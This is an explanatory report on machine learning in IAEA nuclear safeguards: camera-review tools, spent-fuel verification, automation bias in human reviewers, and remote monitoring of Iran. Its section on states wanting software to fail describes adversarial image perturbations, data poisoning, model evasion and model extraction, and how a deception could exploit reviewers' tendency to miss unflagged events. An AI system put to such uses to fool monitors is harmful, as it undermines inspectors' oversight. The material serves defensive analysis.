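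*Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that the IAEA built for spent fuel transfers. Cameras send their pictures to dedicated servers, which run the neural network automatically. When an inspector opens the review program, the events are already flagged and listed in a draft report. In tests, the software detected relevant activity far more accurately than the usual motion detection, though that is a weak baseline because shadows and passers-by can trigger it.

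The IAEA has authorised this type of software at seven Canadian facilities, which implies that it was satisfied with the results. An outsider would also want to know what the agency required, such as the lowest acceptable recall and the number of transfers in the test.

### From 700 events to 11

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a surveillance-review tool that Euratom's inspectors train themselves. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) explains that plants differ so much that each task needs its own training or fine-tuning, and that inspectorates cannot send sensitive pictures to an outside firm for labelling. Inspectors therefore label some examples while reviewing footage, and the software adapts a ready-made network to those examples.

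According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool reduced the events for close manual review from 700 in a six-month period to 11. Euratom is now introducing it at installations across the EU. The centre says the tool still spots "everything that matters" and describes a long period of testing with inspectors, but it does not give a missed-event rate or say how many cameras or plants produced the 700 events.

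Even if all 11 events were relevant and inspectors found nothing of interest in the other 689, this would be weak evidence that the tool rarely misses relevant events. A tool that misses almost a quarter of them on average would still have about one chance in twenty of catching all 11. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool misses fewer than one relevant event in a hundred, testers would need about 300 known relevant events and no misses. Euratom may have tested it on that many events at other plants, but the 98 per cent cut in workload does not measure how many relevant events the tool misses.

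Those 300 events would also be legitimate, because known cases of diversion are far too rare to provide a test set. A state that wanted to remove fuel would have every reason to avoid a movement that looks like a routine transfer, which is a problem for any program that learns from examples of normal work. Scene-change detection is crude, but it responds to unfamiliar containers as well as familiar ones, whereas a network that has learned to recognise casks may ignore an unfamiliar container.

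Several approaches could reduce this risk. The IAEA plans to add the European tool to its review program alongside its existing object detection, and two networks trained differently may miss different things. In 2021, a joint team from the IAEA, Brookhaven and Sandia began exploring a network that learns without labelled examples and flags unexpected behaviour. The agency's January 2025 workshop on AI suggested trying models that handle both images and text for the same purpose. An inspectorate could also keep the old scene-change detector running at important times and places, and accept the false alarms.

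#### When less work means better detection

The lighter workload could still improve detection, because an inspector with 11 events to study will probably study each one more carefully than an inspector with 700. Suppose an inspector would recognise 80 per cent of suspicious events without the tool, and 98 per cent of the suspicious events it flagged. If the tool flagged 95 per cent of suspicious events, overall detection would rise to about 93 per cent. If it flagged only 70 per cent, detection would fall to about 69 per cent. The tool would need to flag just under 82 per cent to match the inspector working without it.

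All these figures are invented. To get real ones, an inspectorate would have to test its staff as well as its software. Sandia has run experiments on how well people check a program's output. The inspectorate would also have to stage suspicious movements, or create realistic images of them, and mix them into ordinary footage. Participants at the IAEA workshop were interested in artificial training images but wanted the agency to check how well the images worked in real conditions.

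In January 2026 the IAEA listed better statistical methods for assessing detection probability among the capabilities that need outside support. The November programme for its *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026) had places for papers on deploying AI and on overseeing AI tools throughout their working lives. Xinhua's report on the opening gives figures for the agency's cameras, seals and samples, but no test results for AI.

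### Is all the fuel still there?

Cameras can show that a cask moved, but not whether an assembly still contains all its fuel. An assembly is a bundle of thin rods, also called pins, and a state might replace only some of them with dummies. Specialists call this a partial defect. It is harder to find than a missing assembly because the remaining rods are still highly radioactive.

Inspectors usually measure spent fuel while it is in its cooling pond. They record its gamma rays and neutrons, and photograph its Cherenkov glow. They compare the results with the operator's declarations of the fuel's original enrichment, energy output and cooling time. Cherenkov imaging is the most common of these methods, according to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019).

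Machine learning can help when measurements are hard to interpret, as they are in passive gamma emission tomography. In this technique, detectors record gamma rays leaving a fuel assembly in many directions, and a computer reconstructs a cross-section showing the individual fuel pins. The pins emit plenty of radiation, since a single pin can undergo about ten trillion radioactive decays a second, but they also absorb much of each other's gamma rays. A pin in the middle can therefore look faint, which makes it harder to tell from an empty position.

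*Quantitative Imaging and Automated Fuel Pin Identification for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) describes software that combines machine learning with a physical model of the radiation to sharpen the picture, identify missing pins automatically and estimate how radioactive each remaining pin is. The physics helps because developers can simulate an assembly with any pin missing and know the right answer, whereas nobody can simulate everything that might happen in a busy reactor hall.

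Results have been mixed. Sokolov reported in 2021 that AI methods for gamma and Cherenkov measurements were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but not accurate enough to make decisions on their own. In 2026 the IAEA still listed the efficient detection of partial defects in spent fuel among the 17 capabilities for which it most needed outside help.

Fuel in dry storage is even harder to verify. Once the operator has closed a cask, the outer fuel shields the fuel in the middle. *Nu Tools* (2021) points out that gamma and neutron measurements from outside then have little or no sensitivity to a removal from the centre. Better software cannot solve this, because it can only interpret radiation that reaches the detector. Inspectors have to rely on an earlier measurement and on seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge since then, but both can fail. *Neutrino Detectors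 as Tools for Nuclear Security* cites evidence from 1983 that people can open and close seals without leaving a trace, and notes that someone can unplug or block a camera, by accident or on purpose.

Camera software matters more for fuel in closed casks than for fuel in ponds, where inspectors can measure the fuel again if the software misses something. They may have no practical way to do this with a closed cask, so a missed event could leave a gap that nobody knows about.

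### Robots and pocket assistants

Robots have made more modest but practical progress. The IAEA has authorised its floating Cherenkov robot for checking spent fuel in storage ponds. The agency reports that the robot improves accuracy and lets inspectors check covered ponds. The robot mainly helps by putting a camera where it would be difficult or unhealthy for a person to work, which would be useful even without AI.

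Sandia is working on a more ambitious idea, a digital and robotic assistant called INSPECTA that would accompany an inspector round a plant. In *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections*, Shoman, Williams and colleagues describe early successes with tasks such as examining seals, finding information and taking notes. The software runs on the device itself, so inspectors can use it even if a plant's information-protection rules prevent them from sending pictures to a distant computer.

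After two and a half years, Sandia had shown these abilities at laboratory scale. A plant would be harder to work in, with poor light, noise and seals in awkward positions. Seal examination would make a good trial because the IAEA checks many seals, and Sandia could tamper with some test seals to measure how often tampering goes undetected. The equivalent rate for diversion is harder to obtain. The IAEA has asked for help expanding its use of robots but has not listed this among its most urgent needs.

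### Documents and invented answers

Analysts at headquarters also go through scientific papers, trade records and news reports in many languages. The IAEA uses machine learning to collect and process this material, and analysts then decide whether each item is accurate and relevant. The agency wants more items to pass this check. The department also has software that helps transfer paper declarations into its databases.

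A large language model could do more, such as summarising a hundred articles or answering questions about them. But it can also produce convincing, false answers, known as hallucinations. For example, it might name a real company as the supplier of a plant's vacuum pumps when that company never sold the plant anything. The IAEA workshop concluded that hallucinations are inevitable in current generative AI because the models work by probability.

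The workshop advised the agency to look for ways to detect and reduce misleading answers. It also described retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model specialist knowledge. The software searches a chosen collection of documents for passages related to the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer with references to them. An analyst can check that the references support the answer. The method is also cheaper than retraining a model, which takes a lot of computing and has to be repeated as information changes.

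References help analysts catch invented claims more than they help them notice missing evidence. If the search finds three articles about the pumps but misses a fourth that contradicts them, the answer may describe all three accurately and still mislead the analyst, who would see no sign in the text that anything was missing. Workshop participants called the underlying problem "Knowing When You Don't Know" and warned that any search system may return a wrong answer.

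To reduce factual errors, the participants suggested that the agency assess knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, companies, places and equipment. A graph might link a company to a shipment and the shipment to a plant, and an analyst or another program could check a model's answer against those links. The participants thought older and smaller models could be easier to examine, and sometimes more accurate, for narrow tasks such as sorting documents. Small models also suit the agency because it does some of its analysis on a secure network with no outside connection.

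### What the IAEA does not want AI to do

The workshop participants ruled out AI recommendations on safeguards conclusions and said people must keep control of the process and findings that lead to those conclusions. They also wanted staff to keep checking the quality of AI output once a tool is in use, especially where nobody can fully explain how a model reached its result.

The reason for this is practical as well as legal. An adverse finding may amount to an accusation against a government, which will demand to see the evidence. Inspectors can show it a picture of a cask in the wrong place, even if an AI program found the picture for them. They could hardly defend an accusation based on a high score from a program that nobody could explain.

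Flagging events in video fits this limit fairly well, since a person examines every flagged event. But the software also determines which events do not get that attention. If the European tool wrongly sets aside one event out of 700, the inspector may draw the conclusion without examining that event closely. Keeping people in charge of conclusions does not protect against this kind of error.

An inspectorate could guard against the tool wrongly rejecting a relevant event by checking some of the rejected events at random. If one relevant event were hidden among the 689 rejected, a check of 100 would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding it, which is poor protection against a single diversion. But if the tool made one such mistake every six months and inspectors repeated the check each time, they would have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes within five years.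 They would review 111 events every six months instead of 11, still far fewer than 700.

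## Can inspectors catch a machine's mistakes and resist deception?

Keeping people in charge of safeguards conclusions protects against software's mistakes only if people notice them. Researchers at Sandia, which helped test the IAEA's camera software, ran experiments to find out how often people do. On average, people did better with a computer's help, but they often missed what the computer had missed.

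### Searching for a letter T

The main experiments used a standard puzzle from psychology. Each image showed ten grey shapes on a cloudy background, and people had to decide whether one of them was a T with its crossbar exactly in the centre. The other shapes had off-centre crossbars, so they looked a little like an L. The puzzle requires no knowledge of nuclear plants, but it draws on the same basic abilities as searching a satellite photograph.

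For *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Without help, the participants judged 79 per cent of the images correctly. The researchers then added blue boxes around some shapes and told participants that a machine-learning program, which might sometimes be wrong, had drawn them to mark targets. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves, so they could make the "program" right anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent of the time.

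Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, give the fullest results, with a slightly higher unaided score of 80 per cent. These come from the experiment that varied the aid's accuracy:

| Accuracy of the aid | People's overall accuracy | False alarms they rejected | Unmarked targets they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
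| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

Even with an aid that was right for only half the images, people scored 87 per cent. Correct boxes saved them a search, and they could dismiss wrong ones at a glance. The comparison probably flatters the aid, though, because the researchers required a record of consistently good work from these participants but not from the unaided group. When they dropped this requirement, an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time produced scores of between 80 and 91 per cent, depending on its mistakes and the instructions. They did not test the 50 per cent aid without the requirement.

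The last column of the table matters most for safeguards. People with an aid were worse at finding the targets it had failed to mark than people without one were at finding targets overall (about 74 per cent). Ordinary participants were worse still, finding only 19 to 51 per cent of the unmarked targets. A person has to search the whole image to find an unmarked target, but only has to look at one shape to check a box. Response times suggest that many people did search and still missed the targets.

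People in this experiment also noticed fewer mistakes when the aid was more accurate. They accepted significantly more false alarms from the aid that was 95 per cent accurate than from the one that was 50 per cent accurate, although checking a box was easy. This fits earlier research showing that people are bad at spotting rare things. Later experiments did not show the pattern consistently, perhaps because ordinary participants caught so few mistakes to begin with.

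People found more unmarked targets when they were told that the images without a target were the most important and that they should judge these correctly whatever the program showed. With a 70 per cent aid, they found 51 per cent of the unmarked targets, compared with 28 per cent for people told that all images mattered. Warning people specifically about missed targets did not help them find more. An inspectorate might therefore gain more from a procedure that has people check unflagged pictures than from a reminder that software can fail.

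### One diversion in a thousand pictures

Average accuracy can hide this weakness, because nearly everything an inspector looks at is routine. Suppose 999 pictures show ordinary work and one shows a diversion involving an unfamiliar container. Because the software was trained on standard casks, it has only a 20 per cent chance of flagging the diversion. These figures and the others below are invented, but Sandia's results make them plausible.

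| | No software | Good software | Better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine pictures judged correctly | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Chance of recognising the diversion if the software flags it | – | 98% | 98% |
| Chance of finding it otherwise | 74% | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 pictures | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Chance of catching the diversion | 74% | 60% | 44% |

The bottom row comes from

chance of catching it = *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

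where *f* is the chance that the software flags the diversion, *c* the chance that the inspector recognises it once flagged, and *u* the chance that the inspector finds it without a flag. For the better software this is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.3, or about 44 per cent.

An inspectorate that chose the software with the higher average accuracy would become much less likely to catch the diversion. If the software had a 90 per cent chance of flagging the diversion, the inspector's chance of catching it would rise to 91 per cent. At about 65 per cent, the software would neither raise nor lower the inspector's chance. So the software has to work on unusual events as well as routine ones.

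### Are experts harder to mislead?

Sandia's second task was closer to an analyst's work. People judged whether each photograph showed a cooling tower with the curved, narrow-waisted shape common at nuclear power stations. Other pictures showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. The simulated aid was right 80 per cent of the time. This time the researchers also recruited a few nuclear specialists from their own laboratory.

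Correct boxes helped both the online participants and the specialists. When the aid was wrong, the online participants did worse than they had with no aid, while the specialists did about as well as before. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the hardest tower images. This is encouraging for the IAEA, whose analysts are specialists, but a reactor expert may be close to a novice when looking at unfamiliar enrichment equipment.

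*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a less comforting result from medicine. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers, and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were then wrong more than half the time. Software at a nuclear plant might build up far more trust, since it could be right about routine transfers for years.

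The Sandia experiments used simulated aids and are several years old, so they don't show how accurate today's models are. They tested people, and newer studies of people have mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like those in their real jobs. Many of the other studies used online participants with little reason to care about the answer, a limitation that Matzen and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

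People can also be too suspicious of a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. But readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and overall accuracy was lower when AI gave the first opinion (81 per cent) than when a human did (85 per cent).

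Whether people correct a machine's mistakes seems to depend on the effort required as well as their expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of extra work may be relevant to inspectors, because finding something the software has missed nearly always requires it.

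Most of this research does not test whether people fail to act when a system stays silent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a common way to measure automation bias, which is to count how often wrong advice makes people abandon a correct answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this measure to compare the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found that fewer than one in ten in either group abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice. Its design could not test the effect of a system's silence. The low figure is only partly reassuring, because the worst error for an inspectorate is a system staying silent about a real diversion.

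### The price of more false alarms

Sandia's researchers advise developers to lower the threshold at which software flags something, because people are better at correcting false alarms than misses. More frequent false alarms may also keep people alert. With an aid that was 90 per cent accurate, people rejected 89 per cent of false alarms when these made up two-thirds of its mistakes, but only 50 per cent when they made up one-third.

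*Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that the IAEA's safeguards department said it has "zero tolerance for false negatives" in some machine-learning tools. This is an understandable goal, but it is impossible to meet as a requirement in practice. The only sure way for a program to miss nothing is to flag everything, which would leave inspectors to review all the footage themselves.

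A rough calculation shows how much work a lower threshold might add. Suppose a camera takes about 8,600 pictures a month and each flagged picture takes a minute to check. If the software flags 0.5 per cent of them, the inspector spends about 43 minutes. If it flags 5 per cent, the job takes more than seven hours. Across 1,400 cameras, the agency would need roughly six full-time reviewers at the lower rate and 63 at the higher. Software that groups successive pictures into a single event would reduce both numbers, but the agency still could not keep up with the checking if it set a very low threshold everywhere.

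Matzen and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that too many false alarms can also make people slower and less accurate. It would make sense for the agency to use the lowest thresholds where a miss would be hardest to correct, such as the loading of fuel into dry-storage casks. Elsewhere it could use a higher threshold and check a random sample of the rejected pictures.

### When someone wants the software to fail

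A state with something to hide could also try to cause mistakes. In *Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022), a program correctly recognised a cooling tower in a photograph. The researchers then made a change to the photograph that was almost too small to see, and the program, which they had not altered, no longer recognised the tower. They could also make the program detect a tower where there was none.

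This demonstration used one classifier, so it does not show how often such deception would work against the IAEA's tools or newer models. Sandia's researchers described the contest between attackers and defenders as an active field with "no winners".

Satellite images are an obvious target because so much analysis depends on them. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses threats to the software that analyses them. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025), an earlier conference abstract by the same researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes four kinds of threat. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a program learns. Model evasion alters the input to the finished program, as in Sandia's demonstration. Data inference reveals information about the training data, and model extraction produces a copy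 of the program. The last two do not deceive anyone directly, but a state with a copy of the IAEA's software could study its weaknesses in private.

A state's ability to fool the software depends on what the state can access. Sandia's researchers had the image file itself. A state watched by a commercial satellite controls the ground but not normally the file, and its task is probably harder because the deception would have to work in changing light and weather and from different angles. Inside a plant, the operator controls what happens in front of the camera and may supply its power and data link.

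A person who looked at Sandia's altered photograph would still see a cooling tower, so human review is a good defence against this trick, provided that somebody looks. But Sandia found that people tend to miss what the software leaves unmarked, and a deception that stops the software from flagging a picture exploits that weakness. A deception that produces false alarms is easier to catch, although many false alarms could use up inspectors' time or lead them to ignore the software.

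### Defences that do not depend on the classifier

Authentication protects against altered files. A camera can use a secret key to calculate a code from each picture and attach the code to the file. If anyone changes the picture later, the code no longer matches. The key has to remain secret, so the camera also needs a case that shows whether someone has opened it.

A valid code shows that the picture came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the container in the picture is a dummy. It also doesn't help if someone has tampered with the program that examines the picture, or with its training data. The defences He proposes therefore begin with controlling access to data and models, and include tougher software, better monitoring of the satellite system, staff training and plans for responding to failures and attacks.

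Pictures from the internet often have no such protection. In March 2026, after Iranian drone strikes, satellite images that people suspected were made or altered with AI spread widely on social media, according to CSDE's *Zhao Interviewed by The Financial Times* (2026). Bo Zhao, a geographer, pointed out that even adding colour with AI can make viewers see differences that may not exist. An analyst who finds a suspicious building in such a picture can order a new image from a satellite company, and preferably another from a second company.

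Independent sensors help for a similar reason. If camera software would miss 20 per cent of diversions, a radiation monitor at the same door would miss 10 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, both would miss only 2 per cent. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that one insider falsifies both records, the chance of missing a diversion rises to about 7 per cent. Using separate power, separate data links and different physical principles would reduce that 5 per cent more than adding sensors of the same kind on the same network, which would do little.

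Inspectors eventually have to check the material itself. In Iran, IAEA inspectors have been unable to confirm that material and seals are still where they left them. The Jerusalem Post reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called its current account "our best estimate". Better software might refine such an estimate, but an inspector who can examine a seal and measure the material can establish what is there.

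### Can a state contest a result that nobody can explain?

A state accused of breaking its safeguards agreement has some right to reply. Under the Model Additional Protocol, the IAEA must give the state a chance to clear up a question or inconsistency before drawing a conclusion. Under the standard comprehensive agreement, if the IAEA's board finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, the board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance before acting. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration, so in practice it has to persuade other governments.

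These rights would be of little use if the IAEA's only evidence were a program's score, because the state would not know whether to produce shipping records, open a room or explain a shadow on a roof. If the score led inspectors to take a dust sample and the laboratory found enriched uranium, the state could question how they collected the sample or offer an innocent source for the particles, and nobody would need to understand the program to judge the dispute.

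Explanations from the software may not help inspectors catch its mistakes. Matzen and colleagues point to studies in which explanations failed to bring the expected benefits, or led people to trust a model too much. An explanation may also be hard to share. To contest a score properly, a state might want to know the program's error rates, training examples and threshold, but the same information could help it or another state evade detection. The IAEA has less need to choose between fairness and secrecy if it uses AI only to find leads and bases its case on evidence that people can examine separately.

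A guilty state could also dismiss sound evidence by pointing to the possibility of AI error or fake images. Records showing where each picture came from, who examined it and what other evidence supported it would make this harder.

#### The dispute over Palantir and Iran

The argument over software and the IAEA's findings on Iran illustrates the problem. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board passed a resolution against Iran, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Several outlets have since alleged that the resolution was based on the output of software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company.

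The IAEA's business connection with Palantir has better support than the allegation. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that the IAEA hired Palantir in 2015 to help modernise its safeguards information technology, in a $50 million project called MOSAIC. It cites the agency's own description of MOSAIC as bringing the planning, reporting and review of inspections into one application, which sounds more like administrative software than a tool for accusing governments. But it also cites a Bloomberg report that the agency's inspections in Iran relied on Palantir's data-mining and predictive technology.

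Critics go much further. Transcend's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* says that the basis for the resolution "reportedly" came from the software, and credits another outlet. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) says that Palantir informed the assessments that led to the strikes, and that the system processed about 400 million pieces of data and made predictions from patterns in them. Even if that description is accurate, it does not show that a prediction became a finding. Critics would need something like an internal report in which the agency relied only on the software's output.

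Before the resolution, the IAEA had also reported that inspectors found man-made uranium particles at undeclared locations in Iran, and that Iran had not credibly explained them. Software may have helped analysts decide where to look, but the presence of the particles in the samples did not depend on it.

Grossi denied the allegation at a press conference in New York in October 2025. According to an AI-generated summary by Citizen Portal, he said that AI helps filter and order information, that inspectors draw the conclusions, and that the idea that the agency blindly follows a mysterious platform was "nothing further from the truth". The denial matches the agency's stated policy, but it comes from the agency under criticism.

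ScheerPost's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (2025), a hostile account, quotes a verification adviser who told Bloomberg that false data could corrupt predictive systems "either by accident or design". Even software that only filters and orders information can rank an important document so low that nobody reads it. The IAEA could partly address this concern by publishing what its analysis software does, how it tests for missed information, and whether evidence independent of the software supports each adverse finding.

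## Can satellites, sensors and remote monitoring replace access to sites?

Remote tools can show that somebody has bombed, repaired or visited a nuclear site. They cannot show how much uranium is inside or how enriched it is, so they are a poor substitute for inspectors where a state holds material close to weapons grade. In Iran, the hardest test so far, the IAEA has followed the most sensitive sites almost entirely through commercial satellite images since June 2025, and it no longer knows where the uranium is.

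### Iran before and after the strikes

The IAEA could already monitor less of Iran's nuclear programme before the attacks. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and barred inspectors from the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), they were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot plant at Natanz the next day.

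On 12 June Iran told the agency it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but never went, because Israel began its attacks that day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

Inspectors regained some access. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures. Iran ended that agreement in November but kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, describes the fullest recovery of access so far. The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, and the agency stopped its work once more.

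| Period | Where inspectors could go in Iran |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 June 2025 | Declared facilities, including the three working enrichment plants |
| 13 June to late August 2025 | Nowhere |
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, at least once each; none of the eight damaged ones, and not the new Isfahan plant |
| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | Nowhere |
| June to mid-November 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September |

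The undamaged facility that inspectors did not visit was a building site with no nuclear material.

By November 2026 inspectors had not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites, although a visit had seemed possible in late June. AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported then that Tehran rejected such access. A day later, ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026) reported that Grossi expected visits to enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran.

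The remaining inspections are at Bushehr, the site that worries the agency least. The plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to Liechtenstein (2026) in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

### 440.9 kilograms

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran held almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those kilograms, and the agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records.

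The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month. In about four weeks before the attacks, the stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms, more than three-quarters of a significant quantity. While the plants were running, even a short gap in checks would have made the estimate out of date.

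The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged those plants, and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has stopped. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived. In June 2026, in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, the IAEA wrote that it could not provide any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

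Iran had stored some of the uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature. All 440.9 kilograms would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds. The operator has to divide it among many small containers to prevent a chain reaction, but a few vehicles could still move it.

### What each tool can establish

| Tool | What it can establish | What it cannot show |
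|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | New buildings, craters, vehicles, blocked tunnel entrances | Anything under a roof, underground or beneath cloud |
| Radar satellite | Changes to the ground and to structures, by day or night and through cloud | What a building is for, or what a vehicle is carrying |
| Thermal satellite | Whether a large reactor is giving off heat | Whether a small or deeply buried plant is running |
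| Environmental sample | The enrichment of particles found at one spot | How much material was there, or where it went |
| Cameras, seals and sensors that send data | Whether anyone has opened or moved an item, and in some cases how enriched the uranium in a pipe is | Anything out of their range, or after someone disconnects them |

An optical satellite takes ordinary photographs, and the best commercial ones can pick out objects well under a metre across. A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the echo. If it passes over the same place twice, a computer can compare the position of the returning waves in their cycle and calculate how far the ground has moved towards or away from the satellite:

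movement = wavelength × phase change / 4π

Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use a radar wavelength of about 5.6 centimetres, so one full cycle of phase change (2π) means a movement of 2.8 centimetres. Analysts can use these phase changes to find ground that has sunk, perhaps because of tunnelling, but they cannot tell from them whether a tunnel is for uranium or missiles.

Thermal images work best on reactors. A power reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity also releases about 2,000 megawatts of heat, which warms the sea or river beside it. Centrifuges produce far less heat, and if they are deep underground, the rock spreads it out.

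Samples are the only item in the table that can show what enrichment a plant reached in the past, because a laboratory can measure particles one at a time. But someone has to visit the plant with a cloth to collect them. Someone also has to visit to install cameras and sensors, which then need the state's cooperation. Under the 2015 deal, the IAEA had an online monitor in Iran that measured the enrichment of gas as it flowed through the pipes. It last provided information in June 2022.

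An inspector generally weighs a container of uranium and measures its radiation at close range, or takes a sample, to find out how much uranium it holds and how enriched the uranium is. Uranium-235 gives off weak gamma rays that a container and a few metres of rock will stop, so no satellite can detect them.

### Vehicles at a tunnel entrance

In early 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The vehicles might have been bringing repair crews, taking uranium out or strengthening the entrance against another attack. On 6 February the IAEA told Iran what it had seen and asked to inspect the tunnels and check the uranium there. Iran replied the same day that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", and did not agree to a visit. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its nature or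 purpose.

During the war that followed, satellites were good at showing damage, but the damage revealed nothing about the missing uranium. By 3 March the IAEA could see that bombs had damaged the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. It later found a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, which mattered for safety because a hit on a working reactor could spread radioactive material.

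The new enrichment plant is an even harder case. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA's November report, in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is somewhere in the Isfahan tunnels. If they are right, satellites have photographed the ground above it many times, but the images have not settled these questions.

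#### Would better software find it?

Machine learning can speed up searches for things that look distinctive from above. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained a neural network to look for air-defence sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Analysts using it needed 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours when searching by eye, and were about as accurate, at roughly 90 per cent.

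Those sites have launchers laid out in a recognisable pattern. An enrichment plant can look like a warehouse, and there are too few of them to provide many training pictures. False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose software searched 100,000 one-kilometre squares for a single hidden plant, with a 90 per cent chance of flagging the right square and a 1 per cent chance of flagging any other. It would flag about 1,000 innocent squares. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, analysts would have about 100 innocent squares to rule out, and they often could not do so from pictures.

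Software is likely to be more useful at places the IAEA already watches, where it can compare new pictures with older ones and alert an analyst to fresh digging or traffic. A state may try to fool it, as Sandia's altered photograph of a cooling tower suggests. At Isfahan, though, the analysts noticed the vehicles but had no way to look inside.

### Who controls the pictures?

The 2026 war also showed that the supply of commercial images can be cut off. Planet Labs, an American satellite company, first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers it would indefinitely withhold images from 9 March onward, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In its email, obtained by the Columbia Journalism Review, the company said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this voluntarily. Planet had earlier said the delay was meant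 to stop opponents from using the images to target allied forces and civilians.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted images of the region. According to New Space Economy (2026), the company said it was applying its own long-standing controls and that the government had not contacted it directly.

Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times report of new American pressure on companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones. At the end of that month, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were withholding images of the war at Washington's request.

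The IAEA could still get some satellite images despite these limits. Iran reported an attack on its heavy-water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and by 29 March the agency had seen the damage in a commercial image. Planet's ordinary customers were waiting at least four days for images at the time, so the agency probably had another supplier or special terms. It can also buy from companies outside the United States, and Europe publishes free images from its Sentinel satellites, though they show much less detail.

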